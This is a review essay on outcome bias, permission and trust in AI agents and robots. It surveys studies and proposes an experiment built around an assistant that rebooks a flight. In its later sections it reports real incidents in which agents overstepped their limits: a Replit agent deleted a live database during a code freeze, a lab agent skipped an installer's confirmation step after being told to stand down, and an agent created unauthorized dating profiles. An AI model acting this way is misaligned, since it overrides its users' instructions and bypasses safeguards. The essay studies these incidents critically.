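Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalyzed two online experiments to see how people rate the machine itself. Participants searched a series of buildings with a simulated robot, which entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. They could follow or ignore this advice. The gear always worked, but using it took time, and anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation.

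The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings and recommendations, so everyone who worked with a given version got the same good and bad advice in the same order. Any difference in how their missions went came from their own choices. Afterwards, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on ability, benevolence and integrity. The benevolence items included "The robot is concerned about my welfare", and one integrity item was about whether sound principles seemed to guide its behaviour.

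Gurney and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with each of several factors while the others stay fixed:

rating = baseline + *a* × share of correct choices + *b* × share of times the participant followed the robot + an adjustment for the robot's version

The relevant number is *a*, the predicted change in the rating if a participant went from getting every choice wrong to every choice right.

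| Trait | First experiment (24 choices) | Second experiment (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3.02 (199 people) | 4.52 (159 people) |
| Integrity | 1.91 (199 people) | −0.71, not significant (159 people) |
| Ability | 0.12, not significant (78 people) | 3.03 (159 people) |

Each additional correct choice went with a benevolence rating 0.126 points higher in the first experiment (3.016 ÷ 24) and 0.100 points higher in the second. Someone who made ten more correct choices out of 45 in the second experiment would rate the same robot about one point more benevolent on the seven-point scale.

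Only benevolence showed the pattern in both experiments. The first experiment's result for ability is close to uninformative, because few participants completed those questions and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.7 to 3.0. In the second, the coefficient for ability was significant, but adding the participants' choices to the model did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.079). Gurney and colleagues call this weak support. The integrity scale had only three items, which may explain why its results were unstable.

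Holding the share of advice followed constant means comparing people who followed the robot equally often. Of two such people, the one with more correct choices followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The other walked unprotected into more of the buildings that the robot had wrongly called safe, or wasted more time on unnecessary gear. The robot gave both the same advice, but its mistakes did more damage to the second person, who then thought it cared less about them. This is much like marking down a careful rebooking because of a cancelled flight, except that the robot's advice really was mistaken.

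The researchers did not assign good and bad missions at random, so other explanations remain. Participants who paid closer attention may have made better choices and also thought more highly of the robot. Someone who believed from the start that the robot meant well might have read its messages more carefully. Gurney and colleagues suggest an experiment that would hold everyone's performance constant and vary only their mood. They offer several possible causes, including that people in a bad mood give lower ratings and that blaming the robot is more comfortable than blaming oneself.

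If the finding holds for AI assistants, a bad result may affect users' beliefs about an assistant's motives more than their beliefs about its skill. The traveller might accept that the software is good at finding flights but think that it doesn't act in her interest. That belief could influence what she lets it do without asking more than doubts about its skill would.

### Trust after each success and failure

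People's trust in a machine falls further after a failure than it rises after a success. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a robot that first did a task well and then failed. On a scale from 0 to 100, their trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0, below its level before they worked with the robot. It rose to 65.6 after the robot apologized with a sad face. In another task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and then rose to 61.8.

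Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked people's trust in a decision aid from one test to the next. Seventy-five participants studied 150 pictures and then did 40 memory tests, each time picking which of two pictures they had seen. In each test, they gave a first answer, received a suggestion from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. Because there were only two options, they could also tell whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in it from 0 to 100.

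| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong suggestions lowered trust about three times as much as right ones raised it. Someone who is simply learning how accurate the aid is should also react more strongly to wrong suggestions. Suppose a user thinks the aid is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. One more right answer makes it 9 out of 11, or 81.8%, a gain of 1.8 points. One wrong answer makes it 8 out of 11, or 72.7%, a loss of 7.3 points. The loss is four times the gain because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so gains and losses cancel out over many trials. For an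 aid that is right 70% of the time, the loss should be 2.3 times the gain. Trust rated on a slider is not the same as an estimate of accuracy, but the asymmetry alone is not evidence of bias.

Outcome bias would show up as a different reaction to the same performance by the machine. Yang and colleagues found it in one comparison. When a participant's first answer was right and the aid's suggestion was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched and got it wrong, and by 3.7 if they kept their answer and got it right (d = 0.36). Participants lost less trust over the same kind of mistake when it did no harm. When the aid's suggestion was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if the participant took it and by 1.6 if they didn't, but that difference was not significant.

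Yang and colleagues suspect that people protect their self-esteem by giving an aid less credit than it deserves for rescuing them. Surprise may also explain the extra loss of trust. People are more likely to give up a correct answer when they trust the aid more at that moment, and an error then surprises them more.

These participants could always tell a good suggestion from a bad one, because each picture had a correct answer. A cancelled flight doesn't show in the same way that the assistant was wrong, and how much trust the traveller should lose in it depends on whether they can see what it checked.

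When people do have something to learn, they often learn too little. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI system for three kinds of task. The system was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Before each answer, participants chose whether to rely on the system. Afterwards they learned whether it had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time. On average, their estimates moved in the correct direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

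The same researchers reanalyzed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that this average combined two kinds of reaction. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were about 95% of the size that Bayes' rule required. That figure makes people look more responsive than they are because it leaves out the estimates that did not change, and some participants may have left the slider alone to avoid the effort of reporting a small change. But the participants who never moved it started no closer to the truth than the others and ended up further from it.

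Participants were slightly more likely to change their estimates after the system's errors than after its successes, even allowing for how surprising each result was. This is some sign that people pay extra attention to errors, but the researchers treat it as tentative because an estimate already near 100 has little room to rise. More often than not, participants left their estimates unchanged after a single result.

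Experience with one task also affected expectations for the next. Participants who ended a task with an estimate ten points higher began the next one about three to four points higher, although the system's accuracy differed completely between tasks. Some carry-over is sensible with a real assistant, because the same software does every task and a careless design may affect them all. But a traveller whose assistant has just made grammatical mistakes in an email might also think less of how it handles flights, and then judge its next rebooking partly by a result unrelated to travel.

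## Studies of AI systems that act beyond their instructions

In the experiments on advice, delegation and investment, the machine did a job that somebody had given it. A few recent studies look at AI systems that do more than their users asked. Most people in these studies would object if the traveller's assistant changed her ticket without permission, even if the change got her there on time. But the researchers didn't vary the result, so their studies can't show how much a bad result would increase the objections.

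### Good work that nobody approved

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files and send emails. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
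| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check whether an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most students thought the email adequate or good, but all 20 complained that the agent had sent it without checking with them. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted at all, even though it did the work competently. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a new file, although the schedule was useful.

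High stakes alone don't explain the reaction. The researchers considered the assignment check the most serious task, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file, yet the students had little desire for the agent to ask first. The agent only told them which file to submit, and they could check it themselves before submitting, whereas an email reaches someone else and can't be taken back.

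The study is a weak test of unrequested action because the task was to write the email and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused for a review. So the agent had permission, but the students did not get to review the draft first. They also rated the email as the least successful task, so weaker writing may explain part of the drop in trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the ratings.

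The email went to a test account, so no professor read it, and the students objected without knowing whether it had done any good or harm. That suggests people mind not being consulted even when they have seen no bad result.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separated permission from the quality of the work more cleanly, because the agent's work was correct in every log. Thirty students and professionals read logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week, imagined being the user, and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On day 4, it adds a session without asking and then reports what it did. The session covers the right phrases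 and is in a free slot.

On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when the agent went from following the user's wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 when it started following them again. In logs where the agent behaved well, slipped once and then behaved well again, average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants considered the agent's last action appropriate (4.71 out of 5).

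The 1.86 points also include cases of the opposite mistake, in which the agent kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead. One participant stopped trusting an agent for this reason. To find out which mistake people mind more, Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's preference and one that followed the preference but left out a detail, such as the meaning of one phrase. The agent that followed the preference was chosen by 68.3% of participants when the user required approval, but by only 15.0% when the user had told the agent to act on its own.

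Most participants would accept slightly worse work to avoid an unapproved action, but few would accept it to avoid a needless question. When the two agents' work was equally good, participants chose the one that followed the user's preference 88.3% of the time, so they didn't simply like being asked. Still, nearly a third preferred the agent that ignored a clear instruction, even though its only advantage was one extra detail. For those people, good work seems to excuse acting without permission.

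The same paper used two AI models as judges, and they judged the agents more leniently than people did. When asked how much a user would trust each agent after a series of tasks, they gave trust scores that followed the quality of the work (a correlation of 0.70) much more closely than whether the agent had acted with the independence the user wanted (0.23). Claude Opus 5, for example, matched the user's preference in 52.4% of cases, but the judges gave it 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable. A company that relies on AI judges to test its assistant could therefore miss the behaviour that human participants penalised most.

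### Overriding an instruction for a good reason

An assistant sometimes oversteps because it thinks the user is making a mistake. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people about invented conversations with AI systems. In one, a user in the military asks an AI to analyse the weather and advise whether to advance. The AI does the analysis but bypasses the user and sends its advice to high-ranking superiors, declaring the commander's approval "inconsequential".

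Twenty of the 28 (71%) called this bad behaviour. Many complained that the AI had acted without consent or gone beyond the request. Five others were torn, generally because they thought the AI was acting for safety and so was probably right to break protocol. The published summary of the scenario doesn't include what happened after the superiors got the advice, so these five were excusing the AI because of its motive. They might have been more forgiving if they had learned that its warning saved lives, and less forgiving if it had caused a needless retreat.

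Several people wanted to know what the user had told the AI beforehand and what the organization's rules allowed. People asked the same about an AI that locks a worker out of everything except work for 48 hours so the worker will meet a deadline. Twenty-one people called that bad, and most of the other seven were unsure whether the worker or a manager had asked for it.

The AI in these conversations is also unpleasant. It tells the commander's side that its analysis is superior and the worker that "conformity to my plan is the only way forward". Some interviewees may have disliked its tone more than its overstepping, and Banks did not include a polite AI for comparison.

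Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, found that a machine can gain trust by disobeying an instruction. The participants were 55 volunteers from two US Navy centres who passed attention checks. They read about two warehouse robots that behaved identically until a worker told each to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One robot obeyed, and the other refused, explaining that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations.

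Participants were more willing to rely on the robot that refused than on the obedient one, rating them 4.38 and 2.86 on a seven-point scale, a large difference (d = 0.98). They also thought the robot that refused was more competent and more ethical. On an 11-point scale, they rated it 2.18 points lower than the obedient one for performing exactly as instructed and 0.76 points lower for being predictable. People disagreed so much about predictability (the standard deviation was 3.94) that the difference could easily be chance, although an earlier study by the same researchers found a similar one.

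This evidence supports justified refusals, which differ considerably from unrequested actions. After a refusal, the pallet stays where it was, and the worker can still move it or repeat the order. If an assistant changes a ticket without being asked, the traveller must accept the new flight or get the old one back. The robot was also clearly right to refuse, and its reason was easy to check. Briggs and Wasylyshyn note that they did not test a robot that refuses when there is no hazard or overlooks a real one. They suspect that such errors could make people trust it less than a robot that always obeys.

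In a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips, people's trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched their own moral view. This may explain why most of Banks's interviewees condemned the AI that went over the user's head, while the Navy volunteers approved of the robot. People may excuse a machine for overriding an instruction when they agree with what it did. If so, outcome bias could affect their judgment, because a result can change whether they agree. A traveller who was furious about an unauthorized rebooking might approve of it after learning that her original flight never took off.

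### Unrequested actions that people would have approved

Users may welcome an action they did not request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's actions served the user's goals and seven went beyond them. Some participants approved or denied every action, others reviewed only the actions an AI model had picked out, and a third group wrote rules in advance, such as "ask" before spending money or "never" delete anything.

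The table shows how often people approved some of the unrequested actions when the agent asked about them.

| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | AI model chose when to ask | Participants wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
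| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column is high partly because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action didn't see the request, so only the more willing ones answered. Nothing real was at stake either, and people may approve a simulated purchase more readily than a real one. Even so, the differences between actions are large. Nearly everyone would have let the agent call the airport, so few would have had much reason to complain if it had called without asking. Most people in the first two groups didn't want it to announce their trip to strangers.

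These differences could lead to outcome bias in another way. A user who was never asked has to guess what she would have answered, and the result may influence her guess. She may be sure that she would have approved the lounge pass if her flight is delayed for four hours, but just as sure that she would have refused it if the flight leaves on time. Nobody has tested this.

Unrequested help can also put people off before there is any result. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked people to imagine preparing a client presentation and either asking ChatGPT for help or being offered it without asking. Across two experiments with 761 and 571 participants, unrequested help made people feel that their competence and independence were in question. That feeling was associated with less willingness to accept the help or to use the AI in future.

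In the second experiment, the AI either offered help and waited for an answer or helped without asking. People did not find one version significantly more threatening than the other. An assistant that asks first may therefore still annoy its user a little, even though the students wanted OpenClaw to ask. This may be less true of rebooking a trip, because people take professional pride in a presentation, but few travellers would feel that a rebooking reflected badly on their abilities.

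### Dividing the blame between the user and the AI

The experiments described earlier, about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, also measured how much people blamed the system and its user, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the user had asked only for money, and 50 people rated the AI system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

In another experiment, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* compared three versions of the story, and 52 to 56 people read each one.

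| Who decided what | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User wanted money and ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User wanted money, AI system chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI system chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI system 26 points less when the user had ordered the hacking, although it was just as illegal. Permission therefore matters a good deal to how people divide blame. They blamed the system about equally for choosing criminal means to the user's innocent goal and for pursuing a goal of its own, which went further beyond its permission. Perhaps stealing from banks was already bad enough that this difference didn't matter.

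The user got about 50 points even for an innocent request. In a version with the roles swapped, an AI system told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks. The AI system got only about 26 points. People seem to expect more care from a person who instructs an AI system than from an AI system that gives a person the same instruction. When the story included a developer who had not tested the system for this danger, people judged the user less harshly but judged the AI system about the same.

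If a traveller tells her assistant "get me to the conference, whatever it takes", bystanders might hold her partly responsible for what it does next. The experiments can't show whether they would if nothing went wrong, because money was stolen in every version.

### Why an unusual action may strengthen outcome bias

People react more strongly to harm from an action than to the same harm from doing nothing. In the best-known example, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two investors each missed out on $1,200. George sold shares that then did well, while Paul thought about buying those shares but kept what he had. Of the people asked, 92% thought George would feel worse.

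Kahneman and Dale Miller offered an explanation in 1986 with norm theory. People judge an event by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind. When something unusual leads to a bad result, they can easily picture the usual thing happening instead, and they feel worse for it. Acting is usually a bigger break from how things were than doing nothing, so George can imagine having kept his shares more easily than Paul can imagine doing something he never did.

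An assistant that rebooks a flight unasked is unusual because it changes a booking that would otherwise have stayed the same, and does so without the usual instruction. A traveller stranded by the change will immediately think the assistant should have left her ticket alone. If she had asked for the rebooking, she would more readily imagine not having asked, and would blame herself for some of the trouble. Kahneman and Miller expected unusual causes to strengthen good feelings as well as bad ones, so she might also be more pleased by an unrequested rebooking that worked. Both effects would widen the gap between her ratings of a success and a failure.

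Baron and Hershey's third experiment fits this account, since gamble outcomes changed the ratings of people who gambled about twice as much as the ratings of people who declined. 1991 research by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron extends the pattern from regret to moral judgment. Their participants often judged a harmful act worse than a harmful failure to act, even when the person's intention was the same.

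The person who feels more regret is not always the one others blame more, though. In another of Kahneman and Miller's examples, Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Smith often does. Each gives a man a ride and is robbed. Nearly nine in ten people thought Jones would feel more regret, but about three in four thought others would criticize Smith more. An assistant that routinely rebooks flights without checking the fare rules is like Smith. A bad result would surprise its user less, but she might blame it more, and with good reason.

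What counts as unusual also depends on what people expect. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in 2002 that when a football team loses two matches in a row, people think the coach will feel more regret if he left the team unchanged after the first loss than if he changed it. Once something has gone wrong, the normal response is to act. A delayed flight could have the same effect, particularly on a traveler used to an assistant that sorts out delays. She might be more upset if the assistant saw the problem and did nothing than if it acted and the outcome was just as bad.

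Norm theory could also be irrelevant if people condemn any unauthorized action so firmly that the result hardly affects their judgment. Parents in Damnjanović and colleagues' study judged refusing a vaccination this way, rating it very low even when the child was fine.

### The closest experiment so far

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned both whether an AI system had permission to act and how its action turned out. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) comes closest, because two of its experiments randomly assigned which result of an AI system's decision each participant read about. In the story, a hospital uses the system to sort emergency patients. In the first version, a woman arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and the system classes her as non-critical. After eight hours, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication or she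 has a heart attack and dies. The other experiment added versions with a different illness and a different patient.

People blamed everyone more when the patient died. The table gives the difference as Cohen's d, estimated from the published test statistics.

| Who people blamed | First experiment (406 people) | Second experiment (538 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Its developer | 0.30 | 0.32 |
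| The hospital | 0.53 | 0.57 |

This result counts against the inverse outcome effect, in which people blamed a farming robot less when its fertilizer made the neighbours ill. Here the harm was at least as serious and there were humans to blame, yet people still blamed the AI system more after the worse result. The outcome had a larger effect on how much they blamed the hospital, which fits the idea that people look for a responsible human, but they did not blame the AI system less as a result.

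Readers' judgments of this story aren't clean evidence of outcome bias. The story gives no odds, and a patient who dies of a heart attack was probably in critical condition all along. A reader could reasonably conclude that the system made a worse mistake with her than with a patient who only needed medication.

The system had permission to act, since the hospital had installed it to make this kind of decision. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make it seem more independent by telling some participants that it had learned to rank patients without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how independent participants thought it was, so the researchers dropped the comparison. A future experiment would have to make the lack of permission much more obvious to participants.

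In their written explanations, some participants said that it makes no sense to blame software, and they gave the system about 1.4 points less blame on a seven-point scale. Others pointed to the system's part in the decision and gave it about 1.8 points more. Once the researchers took these attitudes into account, what happened to the patient no longer significantly affected how much people blamed the system. An experiment that asks only about blame may therefore mostly measure people's attitudes toward blaming machines.

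### The missing experiment

An experiment that could settle the question would give each participant one version of the flight story. The first flight is running late, and the assistant moves the traveller to a later connection. The versions would differ at random in the following ways:

- **Permission.** When she set up the assistant, the traveller told it to rebook delayed flights on its own, or she never mentioned rebooking.
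- **Odds.** The airline's figures, which she and the assistant have both seen, show a 5% or a 40% chance that a change like this will make the ticket worthless.
- **Result.** She saves 30 minutes, or the ticket becomes worthless and she loses 200 minutes.

With a 5% risk of losing 200 minutes and a 95% chance of saving 30, the rebooking is a good bet because it saves 18.5 minutes on average (0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 200). With a 40% risk, it loses 62 minutes on average (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 200). Either bet can end in the same gain or the same loss. The traveller gives permission in advance because approving the change on the day would make the decision partly hers.

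That makes eight versions. Four more, one for each combination of permission and odds, would leave out the result to test whether a success raises ratings or a failure lowers them. Damnjanović and colleagues did the same for parents' decisions by including a version without a result.

Participants would first rate how good the assistant's decision was, given what it knew, from −3 to 3. They would then answer separate questions about whether it had any right to make the change, how much blame it deserved and whether they would let it rebook again. Comprehension checks would come last, since Aiyer and colleagues thought that asking about the result before the ratings might have drawn attention to it.

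The table below uses invented ratings for the stories with a 5% risk to show what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Permitted, good result | Permitted, bad result | Not permitted, good result | Not permitted, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People ignore the result | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The result matters equally with and without permission | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A good result excuses the missing permission | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
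| An unusual action makes the result matter more | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Missing permission outweighs everything else | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

If a good result fully excuses the missing permission, people rate an unauthorized success as highly as an authorized one. If norm theory is right, they still rate it lower, but the gap between success and failure is about twice as wide as it is with permission. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study lost trust in agents that ignored the user's wishes, even though the work was correct, so it seems unlikely that a good result fully excuses the missing permission. Their results are compatible with any of the other rows. The students who used OpenClaw objected without knowing how the email had turned out, so their answers can't rule out any row.

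The stories with a 40% risk would test whether people reward reckless initiative. Someone judging the quality of the decision would rate all of them below the stories with a 5% risk. The important comparison is between an unrequested change that succeeded despite a 40% risk and one that failed with only a 5% risk. Toubia and colleagues found that people could rate a riskier operation above a safer one if the riskier one succeeded, but both operations were sensible.

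Their data also allow a rough estimate of how many people the experiment would need. The difference between their two groups had a t-statistic of 13.55 with 2,058 participants, which gives a d of about 0.6 (2 × 13.55 ÷ √2058). An experiment with about 44 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. But the main question here is whether the result has a larger effect without permission than with it, and a difference between two effects is much harder to detect.

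If the result shifts ratings by 0.6 standard deviations when the assistant has permission and by 0.9 when it doesn't, the difference is 0.3. Each combination of permission and result then needs about 31 divided by the square of that difference, or roughly 350 people. That makes 1,400 people across the eight versions, and about 2,100 with the four that leave out the result. If missing permission doubled the effect of the result or eliminated it, the difference would be 0.6, and about 350 people would be enough for the eight versions. But if the effect were as small as it was for blame of the hospital's AI system (about 0.3) and missing permission raised it by half, the experiment would need around 5,600 people.

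The choice of action matters as much as the number of participants. If nearly everyone would have approved the action, as with the call to the airport in Yan's study, the lack of permission will hardly affect ratings. If nearly everyone would have refused, ratings may be too low for a bad result to lower them further. The researchers could first ask a separate group whether they would approve each of several actions, without mentioning any result, then use actions that about half of the group would approve. Adding $12 of travel insurance is a candidate, since between 35% and 61% of Yan's participants agreed to it.

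People reading a story lose nothing themselves when the ticket in it becomes worthless. A smaller follow-up could give participants a real bonus and have an AI agent stake part of it on a gamble with known odds, with or without their permission. A random draw would determine the result, as in Ismagilova and Ploner's investment experiment, and participants would then decide whether the agent could handle their next bonus.

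## Reports from agents in everyday use

Thousands of people have described online what AI agents did against their wishes, often after losing files, money or time. Unlike most participants in experiments, these people had something of their own at stake. But people rarely write about an agent unless it annoyed or harmed them, so collections of these reports contain far more bad results than good ones. Researchers can use them to learn what agents do, what damage follows and what users object to, but not to test for outcome bias, which requires knowing whether the same users would have objected if the same action had turned out well.

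### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, three about coding tools and five about AI agents more broadly. They were looking for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They read posts until they had 120 describing such a failure, grouped them into categories, and used a language model to search for categories they had missed. A language model then sorted all the posts into the resulting 23 categories and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

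In 498 of these failures, the agent did work outside the task, and in another 276 it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking for confirmation. Only 81 were complaints that the agent had asked needlessly, so complaints about doing too much outnumbered complaints about asking too much by nearly ten to one. In a check of 95 posts, the model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. These misses probably don't explain the gap, because the model did not miss far more in some categories than in others.

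Biased blame is only one possible reason for the gap. Agents may overstep more often than they ask needlessly, and overstepping can do much more harm. In a follow-up survey, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate the seriousness of different failures from 1 to 5. Needless questions scored 1.93, and bypassing security controls scored 4.24. Users are right to mind an unapproved deletion more than an unnecessary question.

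The counts don't even show which failures are common. When the same 73 people reported which failures they had experienced, the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03).

Counts of reports about agents overstepping are weak evidence of outcome bias, because users could produce the same count whether they judge the action or its result. Suppose, for illustration, that agents overstep 10,000 times and 1,000 of those cases end badly. If users care only about the overstepping, they might report 5% of all cases, whatever the result, which makes 500 reports. If they care only about the result, they might report half of the cases that end badly and none of the others, which also makes 500.

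Counting the posts about oversteps that did no damage would distinguish the two groups, since there would be 450 among the 500 in the first and none in the second. Mittal and colleagues sorted posts by what the agent did, not by how the task ended. Some users do seem to complain about near misses. For the survey, the researchers used a language model to write short scenarios based on real posts. In one, a user tells an agent to work in a single folder, catches it editing files elsewhere and reverses the changes in time, but still finds the episode unnerving.

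Even so, oversteps that went well are probably scarce in these data. Under the researchers' definition, an agent's behaviour could count as a failure even if the task succeeded. But they excluded success stories, and a user who is pleased with an unrequested change is unlikely to describe it as a problem. Other users never find out that the agent did anything extra. The survey participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and users have even less reason to look for an overstep that causes no trouble.

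### Incidents that reached the public record

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They found 950 records that seemed to involve agents, checked each against the news reports behind it, and dropped 255, including 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. The remaining 695 incidents all had bad results and had all attracted public attention.

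The most common problem, in 261 incidents, was that an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In 170 of these, the user was involved at each step. For example, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin. In the other 91, the agent worked largely on its own, as an assistant does when it rebooks a flight.

Because the researchers kept only harmful cases, their collection can't show how often similar actions turned out well. In the flight example, a collection of failures would leave out the 70% of careless rebookings that worked. Readers would also struggle to pick out the failures that followed a careful decision. Wang and colleagues point out that neither repository records how many steps the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could have undone the result.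 Someone judging the agent's decision would need much of that information.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public records may over-represent severe outcomes and rarely include failures caught inside organizations. One minor case that was included involved a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen, at a cost of about $31.

Other collections have the same limitation. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes an agent that set up dating profiles for people, sometimes without their knowledge, and in at least one case used a real person's photos without permission. Someone who met a partner through such a profile would have little reason to report it.

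### Four incidents judged twice

The table judges four incidents first by result and then by what the agent knew and was allowed to do.

| Incident | Judged by result | Judged by knowledge and permission |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a company's live database | Bad, though the user later recovered the data | Bad, because the user had forbidden changes |
| A university lab's agent installs 107 unwanted components | Bad, though limited to the lab's own system | Bad, because the lab had decided against the tool |
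| Claude Cowork deletes family photos while tidying a desktop | Very bad | Probably bad, but the account leaves out what the agent checked |
| An OpenClaw agent cancels a stranger's place on a gym waiting list | Good for the user, bad for the stranger | Bad, because the place belonged to someone else |

#### The deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system was to change. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In later messages, the agent acknowledged that it had run commands without permission.

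The agent's decision was unreasonable, not just unlucky, because it had been clearly instructed to leave the system alone and deleting live data risked an enormous loss. The decision would have been just as bad if the database had turned out to be full of test records.

Lemkin's reactions are more informative than the deletion, because the outcome improved while he was describing it. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he managed to restore it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of an article from The Register, he went back to using Replit on 19 July, the day he posted about the recovery. But he still insisted that an agent must not overwrite a live database. He became more critical the next day, when the agent broke another freeze, although the article mentions no damage from it. So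 Lemkin seems to have cared about the broken instruction as well as the loss. He is only one person, though, and the first breach would naturally have made him more alarmed by the second.

#### The agent with two instructions

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati research lab, where an AI agent handled daily operations and could run any command on its computer. Its instructions were to "ask first" when it was uncertain about anything and to "be resourceful before asking". They did not mention installing software or specify which instruction took priority.

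The agent once recommended installing a new software tool immediately. A second AI agent that reviewed its work objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown that the lab needed it. The head of the lab agreed to wait, and the second agent told the first to stand down, which it acknowledged.

Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded an online discussion of the same tool and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a problem it had found. He replied "continué", which he often used to mean "keep talking". The agent took this as approval and began installing the tool at once.

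The installer stopped to ask for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with a setting that skipped this step. This added 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 existing skills. When later steps failed, the agent tried commands that needed higher privileges, ending with an administrator command that the system blocked. The head of the lab stopped the agent after about 12 minutes, and the lab discovered the full damage only days later.

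If the agent had been given only the two general instructions, trying a promising tool might have passed as reasonable initiative, but the message to stand down rules that out. Even if "continué" could be read as permission, the head of the lab was in the conversation and could have clarified it in seconds, and the agent had no urgent reason not to ask.

The lab also contributed to the failure by giving the agent conflicting instructions and unrestricted access. Cuadros, who built and ran the system, and Maiga acknowledge that this setup made the incident more likely. If the first installation had worked smoothly, the head of the lab might have admired the agent's resourcefulness, even though it would have ignored the same refusal. The incident would then probably never have become a paper.

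#### The family photographs

None of the incidents that Wang and colleagues describe in detail is a clear case of reasonable initiative that failed. The closest involves Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work. A user asked it to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. The user could not see which files the agent was removing.

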